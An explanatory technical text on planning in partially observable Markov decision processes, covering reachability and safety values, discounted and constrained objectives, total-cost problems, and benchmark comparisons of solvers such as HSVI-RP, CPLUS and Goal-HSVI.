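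The one-shot tiger belongs to this class, because listening does not move the tiger. The class also includes models in which the agent sees the state of its environment but does not know which of several sets of transition probabilities applies. For example, a doctor may be able to observe a patient's condition but not which type of disease the patient has. The corridor with four squares does not belong to the class, because an agent that moves east from square 1 may reach square 2 or stay where it is, and it makes the same observation either way.

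The algorithm explores the possible beliefs as a tree. Searching deeper is not enough, because the agent may be able to stay in the same few supports forever. Fijalkow and colleagues define a *support end component* as a collection of supports, with one or more permitted actions for each, in which the agent can remain forever and can get from any support to any other. In the tiger problem, {left, right} with the action "listen" is one. The algorithm has three special steps to handle these components and very unlikely states.

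If the states in a support produce different observation probabilities somewhere in the component, an agent that stays there long enough can tell them apart with arbitrarily high confidence. The algorithm then splits the belief into a separate case for each group of states that the agent can distinguish. In the tiger problem, the value is 0.5 times the value of knowing the tiger is on the left plus 0.5 times the value of knowing it is on the right. Both values are 1, so the algorithm finds a value of 1 without simulating any listening.

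This step is valid because the agent's probability for "left" is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. By a theorem of Doob, a martingale that stays between fixed limits almost surely converges. Every report multiplies or divides the odds by 5.67, so the probability can only converge to 0 or 1.

If no observation inside the component helps tell the states apart, staying there only moves the same probabilities from one set of states to another. Only finitely many beliefs can therefore arise, and the algorithm picks the best belief and action for exiting. In the tiger example, if listening gives no information, the component has a single belief, (0.5, 0.5), and opening either door reaches the goal with probability 0.5.

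The agent may never leave some supports, even though they belong to no component. In the earlier model, for example, a look reveals s₁ half the time but never reveals s₂, so every look fails if the true state is s₂. The algorithm therefore cuts any state whose probability falls below ε/(2n), where ε is the permitted error and n is the number of states. With four states and ε = 0.08, the limit is 0.01. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, its belief in s₁ falls below this limit after seven failed looks, and the algorithm then treats s₂ as certain. An agent that plays accordingly fails with probability 0.5/2⁷, or about 0.004.

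Each split or cut makes the support smaller, and supports never grow in this class, so a branch can contain at most n − 1 splits and cuts in total. The cuts cause a total error of at most ε/2. The agent may leave and re-enter components many times, but Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the undecided part of the tree still shrinks at a steady rate.

The guaranteed running time is triply exponential in the size of the model, and nobody knows whether a much faster algorithm exists. For the tiger example with an error of 0.01, the general formula gives a tree depth of about 8 × 10¹²² levels, but the split step solves the problem within three levels.

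### Tools that compute bounds

For other POMDPs, programs compute lower and upper bounds, which may not meet. Any policy gives a lower bound. Letting the agent see extra information, such as the state, gives an upper bound.

The model checker PRISM replaces the continuum of beliefs with a grid of points. Storm explores beliefs up to a certain depth and uses estimates beyond it. PAYNT searches directly for policies with little memory, and SAYNT combines this search with Storm's. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) introduced HSVI-RP, which improves the lower and upper bounds together. The algorithm repeatedly follows a path through the beliefs, choosing actions that look promising and observations after which the bounds are still far apart, and then updates the bounds along that path.

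Loops make the upper bound hard to improve. In the tiger problem with useless listening, the upper bound starts at 1, because an agent that could see the tiger would always win. An update takes the better of opening a door, which gives 0.5, and listening, which leads back to the same belief and its bound of 1, so repeating the update never lowers the bound. HSVI-RP periodically resets the upper bounds of explored beliefs to their lower bounds, keeps the upper bounds only at the edge of the explored region, and recalculates upwards from there. In this example, this gives the correct value, 0.5.

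Ho and colleagues compared the tools on standard problems, with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The table shows some of their results, including a few they took from earlier papers. "Overapp" is their name for a method that computes only upper bounds. Higher numbers in the names of the Grid-av and Refuel problems mean larger versions.

| Problem | PRISM, both bounds | SAYNT, lower bound | Overapp, upper bound | HSVI-RP, both bounds | HSVI-RP, time |
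|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4 | 0.21 to 1.0 | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.928 to 0.928 | under 1 s |
| Grid-av 20 | no result | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 s |
| Rocks12 | no result | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.75 | 3 s |
| Refuel6 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.672 | 0.687 | 0.672 to 0.672 | 1 s |
| Refuel20 | no result | 0.204 | 0.999 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 1,356 s |
| Drone 4-1 | no result | 0.890 | 0.942 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 7,200 s |

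On four of these problems, HSVI-RP found the value almost exactly. On Refuel20 its bounds are correct but very loose, and on Drone 4-1 combining SAYNT with Overapp gives a narrower range. When a gap remains, the user cannot tell whether more time would close it. Ho and colleagues prove that their lower bound converges if some finite-memory policy is optimal, a condition the one-shot tiger does not meet, and they note that on some problems the upper bound never converges. They say PRISM is guaranteed to converge, but no tool can guarantee this for every POMDP, because it could then approximate every reachability value, which no algorithm can do.

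Another approach is to give a reward of 1 at the goal, discount it slightly at each step, and use one of the many fast programs for discounted rewards. If the goal is n steps away, this multiplies the probability of success by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. On Grid-av 20, where the true value is about 0.782, the program SARSOP gave bounds of 0.028 and 0.049 with γ = 0.95, and 0.781 and 0.782 with γ = 0.99999. But on Refuel6, where the true value is 0.672, its bounds with γ = 0.99999 were still 0.20 and 0.98 after 15 minutes.

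## Discounted reward in the tiger problem

In many applications of POMDPs, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible rather than to succeed with a given probability. The best action then depends on the full belief, even where the support never changes. Discounting future rewards makes the value easier to approximate than a reachability value. Discounted penalties can rank a less safe policy above a safer one, so they are not a reliable substitute for a safety objective, even though they are easier to compute with.

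### One decision left

In the original tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for listening, +10 for opening the door without the tiger and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. The problem restarts whenever the agent opens a door.

Let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. If the agent has one decision left, its expected rewards are:

- open the right-hand door: 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100
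- open the left-hand door: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- listen: −1

Opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if 110p − 100 > −1, or p > 0.9. By symmetry, opening the left-hand door is best when p < 0.1. After one report of "left", p is 0.85 and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5, so the agent should listen again. After two such reports, p is 0.970 and the expected reward is 6.7, so the agent should open the right-hand door. The support of the belief is {left, right} in both cases.

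### A maximum of linear functions

For each belief, the value function gives the best expected reward with a given number of decisions left. With one decision left, it is the largest of the three expressions above, each linear in p. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, for any finite POMDP and any finite number of decisions, the value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief.

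The reason is that a plan for t decisions is a finite tree, which specifies a first action and then a further plan for each possible observation. If the agent commits to one such plan, the plan has a fixed expected reward α(s) from each starting state s. From a belief b, its expected reward is the average of these numbers, Σₛ b(s)α(s), which is linear in b. There are finitely many plans, and the agent picks the best one for its belief, so

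Vₜ(b) = max over plans of Σₛ b(s)α(s)

The graph of such a function consists of flat pieces and is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. So information obtained without a penalty can't reduce the agent's expected reward. With one decision left, the value is −1 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0 or 1, so learning the tiger's position raises the expected reward by 11 for an agent that has no idea where it is.

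### Working one backup

A program does not have to evaluate every plan from the beginning. It can compute Vₜ from Vₜ₋₁ in a step called a *backup*:

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(b, a, o) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, and γ is the discount factor. Bayes' rule divides by P(b, a, o) and the backup multiplies by it, so the factor cancels and the new pieces are still linear.

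Suppose that the agent has two decisions left, with no discounting (γ = 1), and considers this plan: listen, open the right-hand door if the report is "left", and otherwise listen again. If the tiger is on the left, the expected reward is

−1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35

If the tiger is on the right, it is

−1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85

The plan's linear function is therefore 7.35p − 16.85(1 − p). There are 27 plans in total, since the agent can choose any of three first actions and any of three second actions after each of the two reports. Only five linear functions are ever the largest:

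| Plan | Reward if tiger is left | Reward if tiger is right | Best for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open the left door | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |
| Listen, then open the left door after "right", else listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, then open the right door after "left", else listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen, then open the right door | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

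The table does not include the policy of listening once and then opening a door according to the report. Its expected reward is −7.5 wherever the tiger is, which is worse than listening twice.

All five plans begin by listening. At the two extremes, however, the agent could open the door first and listen afterwards for the same total reward. Any discounting makes it better to open the door first, because the agent gets the likely reward of 10 sooner.

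### How the number of pieces grows

If Vₜ₋₁ has k pieces, a backup can produce up to |A|·kᵐ candidates for a model with |A| actions and m observations, because each observation can lead to any of the k earlier plans. For the tiger problem, this is 3k². A program then uses linear programming to test the candidates and keeps only those that are the largest at some belief.

| Decisions left | All plans | Candidates after earlier pruning | Pieces that remain |
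|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

The number of pieces falls at the last step because opening a door first replaces several plans that begin by listening. With four decisions left, opening a door first becomes strictly better when the agent is more than about 93% sure where the tiger is.

For other models, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) notes that even the number of useful pieces can grow faster than exponentially with the number of backups, and that finding them is computationally intractable. Kaelbling and colleagues' *witness algorithm* avoids listing all the candidates. It looks for a belief at which changing the plan after one observation would improve on the pieces found so far, and adds a new piece for that belief. This helps when the final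 number of pieces is small, but not when the value function needs very many.

### Why discounting makes the calculation converge

If the problem never ends, a program can keep applying backups, a method called *value iteration*. Suppose two value functions differ by at most d at every belief. After a backup, they differ by at most γd, because the immediate rewards are the same in both, the expected future rewards differ by at most d before discounting, and choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. A backup is therefore a *contraction*, and repeated backups converge to the same function from any starting point.

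With γ = 0.95, the true value in the tiger problem lies between −20, which the agent gets by listening forever, and 200, which it would get by finding the prize at every step. If the program starts with a value of zero everywhere, its error is at most 200, and 194 backups reduce this to below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, reaching the same accuracy takes 1,146 backups. The program can often stop sooner. Hauskrecht explains that if the last backup changed the value by at most ε at every belief, the new function is within γε/(1 − γ) of the true one, which is 19ε for γ = 0.95.

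Discounting also resolves the difficulty that loops cause in the reachability problem. In the example where listening is useless, the upper bound stayed at 1 without discounting. With a discount of 0.95, each backup multiplies the bound for listening by 0.95, so after 14 backups it is below 0.5, the value of opening a door immediately.

Programs that search through beliefs rely on the same effect. Ho and colleagues describe how the program HSVI2 ends a search path at step t once the gap between its bounds is at most ε/γᵗ. This permitted gap grows with t, so every path eventually ends. Without discounting, the permitted gap stays at ε, and a path can loop forever.

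The value function that value iteration converges to is still convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces, although in the tiger problem it has finitely many. When Kaelbling and colleagues ran value iteration on a discounted version, the structure of the best policy stopped changing after 56 steps. Starting from a belief of 0.5, this policy listens until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other, then opens the other door and starts again. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) introduced a class of policies, called *finitely transient*, whose expected costs are always piecewise linear.

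With γ = 0.95, this policy is worth about 19.4. A policy that used only the support would have to ignore the reports, so opening either door would have an expected reward of −45. The best such policy is to listen forever, which is worth −20. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if the reliability of listening is 0.65 instead of 0.85, the agent should wait for a lead of five, although the supports are the same.

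### What algorithms can and cannot compute

Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps, no larger than the size of the model, is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, and it is as hard as any problem with this property. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* and showed that the problem is NP-complete if the agent observes nothing. They also showed that even with unlimited computing time beforehand, an agent probably can't always choose its best actions quickly while it is running. If the agent can see the states, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, with or without discounting.

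Fijalkow and colleagues note that an algorithm can approximate the value of an infinite run with discounting to any desired precision, because rewards far in the future contribute almost nothing. But Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the value is above an exact threshold. Similarly, an algorithm can approximate the probability of staying safe but can't always compare it with an exact threshold. The 1999 paper also states that its results apply to approximation, but this can't hold for discounted reward, and the 2003 version limits the claim to undiscounted objectives.

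### Using discounted penalties for safety

Fast programs exist for discounted reward, so an engineer might assign a penalty of 1 to a crash and use one of these programs to minimise the expected penalty. But discounting reduces the penalty for a crash at step t to γᵗ, so late crashes count less than early ones.

Suppose one policy is certain to crash at step 100, and another has a 1% chance of crashing at step 1 and is safe otherwise.

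| Discount factor | Cost of a certain crash at step 100 | Cost of a 1% chance at step 1 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0059 | 0.0095 | certain crash |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.0099 | 1% chance |

The preference changes at a discount factor of about 0.9545. A larger penalty does not change the preference, because it multiplies both expected losses by the same number. A discount factor of 0.99 is not safe in general either, because the agent would then prefer a certain crash at step 460 or later to the 1% chance.

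Discounted reward works as a substitute for the safety objective in one case. If some policy can stay safe with certainty, and crashes are the only source of reward or penalty, then an optimal policy never crashes, whatever the discount factor, because any chance of a crash would raise its expected penalty above zero. Reasoning over supports already solves this qualitative problem.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that no reward, however elaborate, always works if the designer has to choose the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. This holds even if the states are visible and the rewards depend on the whole history.

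Their proof uses a reachability objective. For example, one action leads straight to the goal with probability 0.99 and otherwise to a dead end. Another leads to a waiting state, from which the environment moves to the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. The second action is better because it reaches the goal almost surely. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.95, the expected discounted reward is about 0.94 for the first action and only 0.018 for the second. For any other choice of rewards and discount factor, there are transition probabilities that cause the same problem. Alur and colleagues note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

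They also found that discounted reward and safety differ for agents that have to learn the transition probabilities by trial and error. For discounted reward, some learning algorithms have a bound on how often their policy will be clearly worse than the best one. The bound depends on the size of the model, the permitted error and the required confidence, but not on the unknown probabilities. No learning algorithm has such a bound for safety.

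### Approximating safety with a discount close to 1

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, show that discounted penalties can nevertheless approximate safety. They give a penalty of 1 when the environment first enters a bad state and no reward or penalty at any other time. For every policy,

probability of staying safe = 1 − (limit of the expected discounted penalty as γ tends to 1)

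In the four-state chain where half of the runs stay safe, one minus the discounted penalty is 0.570 for γ = 0.95, 0.515 for γ = 0.99 and 0.5015 for γ = 0.999. This value is never below the true probability of staying safe, because discounting can only reduce the penalty for a crash.

The discount factor needed for a given precision depends on the policy. If an agent can wait safely and then crash on purpose, then for any fixed discount factor it can wait long enough to make the discounted penalty almost vanish, even though its probability of staying safe is zero. But the best score over all policies does converge to the safety value as γ tends to 1. If vₙ is the best probability of staying safe for n steps, no policy can score more than 1 − γⁿ(1 − vₙ). For fixed n, this bound tends to vₙ as γ tends to 1, and vₙ tends to the safety value as n grows.

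Because a good discounted score does not prove that a policy is safe, Chakraborty and colleagues use the score only to propose actions. Their program, CPLUS, uses a sampling-based planner called DESPOT to choose actions after various sequences of observations, and generalises these choices into a policy with finite memory. The model checker Storm then computes the policy's probability of staying safe, without discounting. If this is too low, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where its policy differs from DESPOT's choice, corrects the policy and repeats the check.

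In their example, a robot on a small grid must stay safe with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. The first proposed policy always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid in four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The corrected policy moves right three times and then alternates between two cells whose colours the robot can distinguish. This policy keeps the robot safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

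Finite memory is enough for such thresholds. If any policy stays safe with probability above α, so does one with finite memory. (The published proof assumes that a run that stays safe must eventually reach a belief from which safety is certain. The four-state chain is a counterexample, but the proof can be repaired by requiring only that the belief come close enough to certainty.)

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's search through beliefs. CPLUS and PAYNT had 600 seconds per problem. The grids have randomly placed holes that the robot must avoid. In the hallway, the robot must move right 50 times and then down. In the card games, one card in a small deck is either missing or duplicated, and the agent draws cards at random until it decides to guess which card it is. The last column gives the success probability that Storm's policy guarantees.

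| Problem | Required probability | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 20 × 20 grids | 0.2 | 5 solved, 7 s on average | 5 solved, 0.01 s | 0 |
| Five 20 × 20 grids | 0.5 | none solved | 4 solved, 0.01 s | 0 |
| Hallway, 50 steps | 0.99 | 139 s | no result | 1.00 in 1 s |
| Five cards, one missing | 0.5 | 45 s | no result | 0.85 in 8 s |
| Five cards, one repeated | 0.5 | no result | no result | 0.51 in 93 s |

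CPLUS did best relative to PAYNT when the policy needed a lot of memory, as in the hallway problem, where it needed 53 memory states. PAYNT was much faster on the grids, where a policy without memory was usually enough. The experiments all used a discount factor of 0.95. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the error from discounting and that it may matter more in longer problems. CPLUS also solved fewer grids at the 0.5 threshold as the grids grew, but the experiments do not show whether discounting was the cause.

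### A cap on expected cost

An engineer can limit injuries directly instead of choosing a penalty for them. A *constrained POMDP* has separate rewards and costs, and the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a cap. This avoids deciding how many prizes an injury is worth, but the belief alone no longer determines the best action.

Suppose the agent can open a door or walk away, the prize is worth 10, and the overall probability of injury must not exceed 0.05. Before deciding, the agent receives a reading from either a reliable or an unreliable sensor, with equal probability. Its belief about the tiger's position is then 0.97 with the reliable sensor or 0.85 with the unreliable one, so opening the door more likely to be safe has a 0.03 or 0.15 chance of injury, respectively.

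The agent should always open the door when its belief is 0.97, since this gives more reward per unit of risk than opening it at 0.85. That uses 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 of the cap and leaves 0.035 for when the belief is 0.85. Opening the door every time at 0.85 would use 0.075, so the agent should open it with probability 0.035/0.075, or about 0.47. If the reliable sensor removed all doubt, the first case would use none of the cap, and the agent could open the door at 0.85 with probability 0.67. The agent's best action at one belief therefore depends on the risk it would have taken at a belief it did not reach.

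*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the best action after one history depends on the cost of the best action after another. Ordinary backups don't work here because they solve each belief separately.

Dynamic programming works again if the program also tracks the remaining budget. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) shows this for models with visible states, in response to an example Haviv published in 1996. In the tiger example, the agent divides its budget of 0.05 between the two cases, allowing an injury probability of 0.03 after the reliable report and 0.07 after the unreliable one, which average to 0.05. The budget of 0.07 lets the agent open the door when its belief is 0.85 with probability 0.07/0.15, which is again 0.47. The best action now depends on both the belief and the budget,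 but the program has to handle an extra continuous quantity.

An agent that meets a cap on expected cost may still exceed that cap on a particular run. If a budget must never be exceeded, as with a limited supply of fuel, the program can include the cost so far in each state. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) does this for the costs of actions. An agent limited to three listens in the tiger problem would have separate states for three, two, one and no listens left, and might open a door at a belief where it would otherwise listen again.

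Requiring zero expected injuries is the same as requiring the agent to stay safe almost surely. The agent may then use only actions that keep it in the winning region, and it needs the full belief only to choose among them.

### Rewards that depend on the belief

So far, the reward for an action has depended on the hidden state, which makes the expected reward linear in the belief. In some tasks, the reward depends instead on what the agent knows. For example, a surveillance robot might earn a reward for being sure where an intruder is.

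If the intruder is in one of two rooms, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the reward could be the larger of p and 1 − p. This is a maximum of two linear functions, so backups still produce convex functions with finitely many linear pieces. A smooth convex reward would need infinitely many pieces, but a program can approximate it from below with tangent lines.

Convexity fails if the reward favours uncertainty, which can happen by accident. Suppose an engineer wants a machine to be safe and gives the agent a penalty of 1 whenever the agent's probability that the machine is faulty exceeds 0.1. The agent currently puts this probability at 0.05, and it can run a free test that is always correct. It gets no penalty if it skips the test, but running the test has a 5% chance of revealing a fault, which would raise the probability to 1 and trigger the penalty. The agent therefore does better by not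 testing.

A penalty for actually running a faulty machine would not have this effect. The expected penalty is 0.05 if the agent runs the machine without testing, and the test lets the agent switch off a faulty machine before it does harm.

The value function in the first version is not convex, so it cannot be written as a maximum of linear functions. Value iteration still converges in principle, because the contraction argument requires only bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. However, a program needs another way to store the function, such as a grid of beliefs, and has to control the errors between grid points. These errors are hardest to control near a threshold like 0.1, where a tiny change in belief changes the penalty from 0 to 1.

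## Total cost until the goal is reached

An object is in the left box with probability p and in the right box otherwise, and opening a box has a cost of 1. An agent that opens the left box first has an expected total cost of p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Opening the right box first has an expected total cost of 1 + p. With p = 0.9, these are 1.1 and 1.9. The support {left, right} is enough to establish that the agent can find the object within two steps. But the support is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which box to open first.

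Starting with the less likely box can be better. Suppose that opening the left box costs 1, opening the right box costs 3, and p = 0.4. Starting on the left costs 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 on average, and starting on the right costs 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Here the agent minimises its expected total cost until it reaches a goal. Costs are not discounted, so a unit of fuel counts the same whenever the agent burns it. When the agent can see the state, this is called the *stochastic shortest path problem*, and *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) lists search among the problem's applications. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) study the version with hidden states in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, looking for the lowest expected cost among policies that reach the goal almost surely.

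### Costs of both signs

If some costs are negative, so that the agent can earn money on the way, no algorithm can approximate the best total cost. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a model in which the agent observes nothing and plays in rounds:

1. The agent spells out a word, and a hidden probabilistic automaton reads it. Before each letter the agent pays 1, and the letter itself earns 1, so the word is free overall.
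2. At the end of the word, the agent earns 1 if the automaton accepts and pays 1 if it rejects. The environment then returns to the start.
3. At the start of any round, the agent can pay 1 to go to the goal instead.

Suppose the automaton accepts some word with probability 0.6. A round with this word has an expected cost of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the agent plays n such rounds and then goes to the goal, its expected total cost is 1 − 0.2n, which is −19 for 100 rounds and −1,999 for 10,000. Each of these policies is certain to reach the goal and is therefore permitted. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the best cost is minus infinity.

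If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 0.5, every round costs at least 0 on average, whichever word the agent picks, and picking words at random doesn't help. The agent does best by going to the goal at once, at a cost of 1.

The best cost is therefore either minus infinity or 1. An algorithm that could estimate it to within any fixed error could also decide whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above 0.5, which no algorithm can do in general. The construction includes costs for the letters, and negative costs that cancel them, to show that the result holds even if every cost before the goal is 1 or −1.

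If the agent could see the state, an algorithm could check whether any cycle has negative average cost, but this problem is undecidable when states are hidden.

### When every step costs something

The problem becomes much easier if every action before the goal costs at least 1. An agent that never reaches the goal then accumulates infinite cost, so any policy that might never reach it has an infinite expected cost. If some policy reaches the goal almost surely, minimising the expected cost therefore rules out every policy that doesn't.

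Suppose every step outside the goal costs 1 in the earlier model, where a look reveals the state half the time. If the agent looks until it knows the state, it needs two looks on average and then one more action, so the expected total cost is 3. If it instead guesses from the belief (0.99, 0.01), the total cost is 1 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the agent enters the disaster state and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. The expected cost of guessing is therefore infinite, as it would be for any positive probability of disaster.

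In the one-shot tiger, the agent can trade safety against effort if an injury adds a fixed cost and ends the task, but not if it leads to a dead end where costs accumulate forever. Suppose that each report costs 1, opening a door costs 1, and an injury costs a further 100. The average total cost is 17.0 if the agent opens a door after a lead of one report, 6.7 after a lead of two, 5.8 after a lead of three and 6.8 after a lead of four, so the agent should wait for a lead of three.

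### What the supports contribute

Chatterjee and colleagues approximate the best cost by planning for a fixed number of steps k and increasing k until the answer is accurate enough. They first compute the winning region for almost-sure reachability, which they use in the approximation.

An action is allowed if it keeps the support in the winning region whatever the agent observes. Without this restriction, a plan for a limited number of steps could include a gamble. From the belief (0.99, 0.01), guessing costs only 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 over the next 100 steps, while looking first costs almost 3. The planner would choose to guess because it doesn't count costs after step 100. The restriction rules out this guess because looking is the only allowed action in the support {s₁, s₂}.

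The region also gives a finite upper bound on the best cost. An agent that picks at random among its allowed actions reaches the goal almost surely, and its expected cost is finite. Let U be the highest such cost over all winning supports and the states in them. In the look model, the agent needs two looks on average to learn the state. It then has two allowed actions, looking again and going to the goal, and needs two more steps on average to pick the second, so U is 4.

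### The algorithm and its stopping rule

For each k, the program computes the allowed policy with the lowest expected cost over the first k steps. Let Tₖ be this cost, and let αₖ be the probability that the policy has not reached the goal by then. After step k, the agent switches to random allowed actions, which cost at most U more on average. This gives

Tₖ ≤ best cost ≤ Tₖ + αₖU

The lower bound holds because stopping the sum at step k can only leave out positive costs. The program stops when αₖU is at most the permitted error ε.

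| Steps planned, k | Lower bound, Tₖ | Probability of not being finished, αₖ | Upper bound, Tₖ + 4αₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.875 | 0.063 | 3.125 |
| 7 | 2.969 | 0.016 | 3.031 |

These figures are for the look model, with ties in cost between actions broken in favour of reaching the goal. For ε = 0.1, the program stops at k = 7.

The program always stops, because a run that has not reached the goal after k steps has already cost at least k. If such runs had a probability above U/k, their cost alone would push Tₖ above U, but Tₖ never exceeds U. So αₖ is at most U/k, and the program stops by k = U²/ε. In the look model this bound is 160 steps, but the program needs only seven.

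The argument fails if some steps cost nothing. Suppose an agent gives a word to a probabilistic automaton at no cost, then stops, and incurs a cost of 1 only if the automaton has not accepted. The lowest expected cost is 1 minus the highest acceptance probability, which no algorithm can approximate. Ho and colleagues similarly explain that solvers for positive costs can't be used directly to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, because they rely on every step costing something and on the goal being reachable from every state. Neither condition holds in general for reachability problems.

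### How large the best cost can be

In the worst case, the best cost is double exponential in the number of states: it grows like 2 to the power of an exponential function. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with prime-length loops like the earlier ones, in which # is safe only at the end of a loop. Here, each step round a loop succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. At the end of a loop, # leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to the start.

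With loops of length 2 and 3, the agent again has to wait for six loop observations in a row, so each trip from the start succeeds with probability 1/2⁶ = 1/64. A trip lasts just under three steps on average, because most trips end early, so the expected total is 190 steps. An agent that could see its position would need 14.

| Loop lengths | Loop states | Expected steps if the agent sees the state | Expected steps if it does not |
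|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5 | 14 | 190 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 17 | 27 | 4.9 × 10⁶³ |

As before, the wait is exponential in the number of states, and the cost is exponential in the wait. (The published estimate is higher than the figures in the last column because it treats every trip as if it ran to its full length, but the growth is double exponential either way.)

The best cost grows at most double exponentially in n, the number of states in the model. If allowed actions are chosen at random, the goal can be reached from every combination of state and support, and there are at most n × 2ⁿ such combinations. The expected time to reach the goal is at most exponential in the number of combinations, which gives the double-exponential bound. The algorithm may also have to plan for a double-exponential number of steps.

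### Results on standard problems

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the algorithm on small mazes with traps, a robot that breaks if it hits a wall, and larger navigation problems. One version computes Tₖ exactly and guarantees a policy within 10% of the best cost. The other uses a modified RTDP-Bel, a program by Bonet and Geffner that simulates runs from start to goal and updates its cost estimate for each belief it visits. The table shows the problems in which every step costs 1, except RockSample, in which a rover examines rocks.

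| Problem | States | Exact version, steps planned | Exact version, time | Exact version, cost | Approximate version, time | Approximate version, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 12 | 7 | 0.5 s | 4.6 | 0.06 s | 4.6 |
| Large maze | 16 | 9 | 12 s | 6.4 | 0.3 s | 6.4 |
| 4 × 3 grid | 11 | 6 | 0.3 s | 3.18 | 0.2 s | 3.68 |
| Robot with unreliable moves | 15 | 10 | 6.6 s | 7.25 | 0.08 s | 7.25 |
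| Hallway | 61 | – | over 20 min | – | 284 s | 6.09 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 with 7 rocks | 3,201 | – | over 20 min | – | 428 s | 6.02 |

The exact version needed to plan only a few steps ahead, despite the double-exponential worst case, but it couldn't handle the larger problems. Most of the difficulty with those came from the beliefs rather than the supports. Computing the allowed actions took 0.03 seconds for Hallway and 4.4 seconds for RockSample.

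The approximate costs for the larger problems are doubtful. In RockSample, each ordinary move has a cost of 50 and the rover must drive off the edge of the map to finish, so the reported total of 6.02 is impossible with the costs the paper describes. The original RTDP-Bel gave a similar figure, 6.14. Both programs may have stopped while their estimates were still far too low.

### Goal-HSVI and its assumptions

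In 2018, Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee's *Goal-HSVI* introduced a faster method with a guarantee by adapting HSVI2, a program for discounted rewards, to total costs. HSVI2 can fail in several ways without discounting.

HSVI's initial upper bound comes from policies that repeat one action forever. If the agent has to play action a and then action b to reach the goal, no such policy reaches it, so the bound is infinite. Goal-HSVI instead starts from a policy that picks every action at random, which has a finite cost if the goal is reachable from every state.

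A search path can also continue for ever. In one example, the agent can finish at any time for an expected cost of about 50, or take another step for 1. The search keeps choosing the cheap step, because the estimates it computes along the way start at 6 and fall towards 3.8, so they never reach 50. Goal-HSVI therefore ends each path after at most

(C / c) · (C − ηε) / ((1 − η)ε)

steps, where C is the highest expected cost of the random policy from any state, c is the lowest cost of a step, ε is the permitted error, and η is a number below 1 that sets how small the gap between the bounds must be before a path ends early. This limit works for the same reason as the stopping rule above: if many runs were still unfinished at that depth, they would already have cost too much. In the two-box problem, opening boxes at random costs 2 on average. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.8, the limit is 192 steps,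 although two are enough. The practical version starts with a limit of one step and raises it when necessary.

Even with a depth limit, HSVI2 might repeatedly follow the same path without changing its bounds. Goal-HSVI keeps a list of the histories it has fully explored and skips them.

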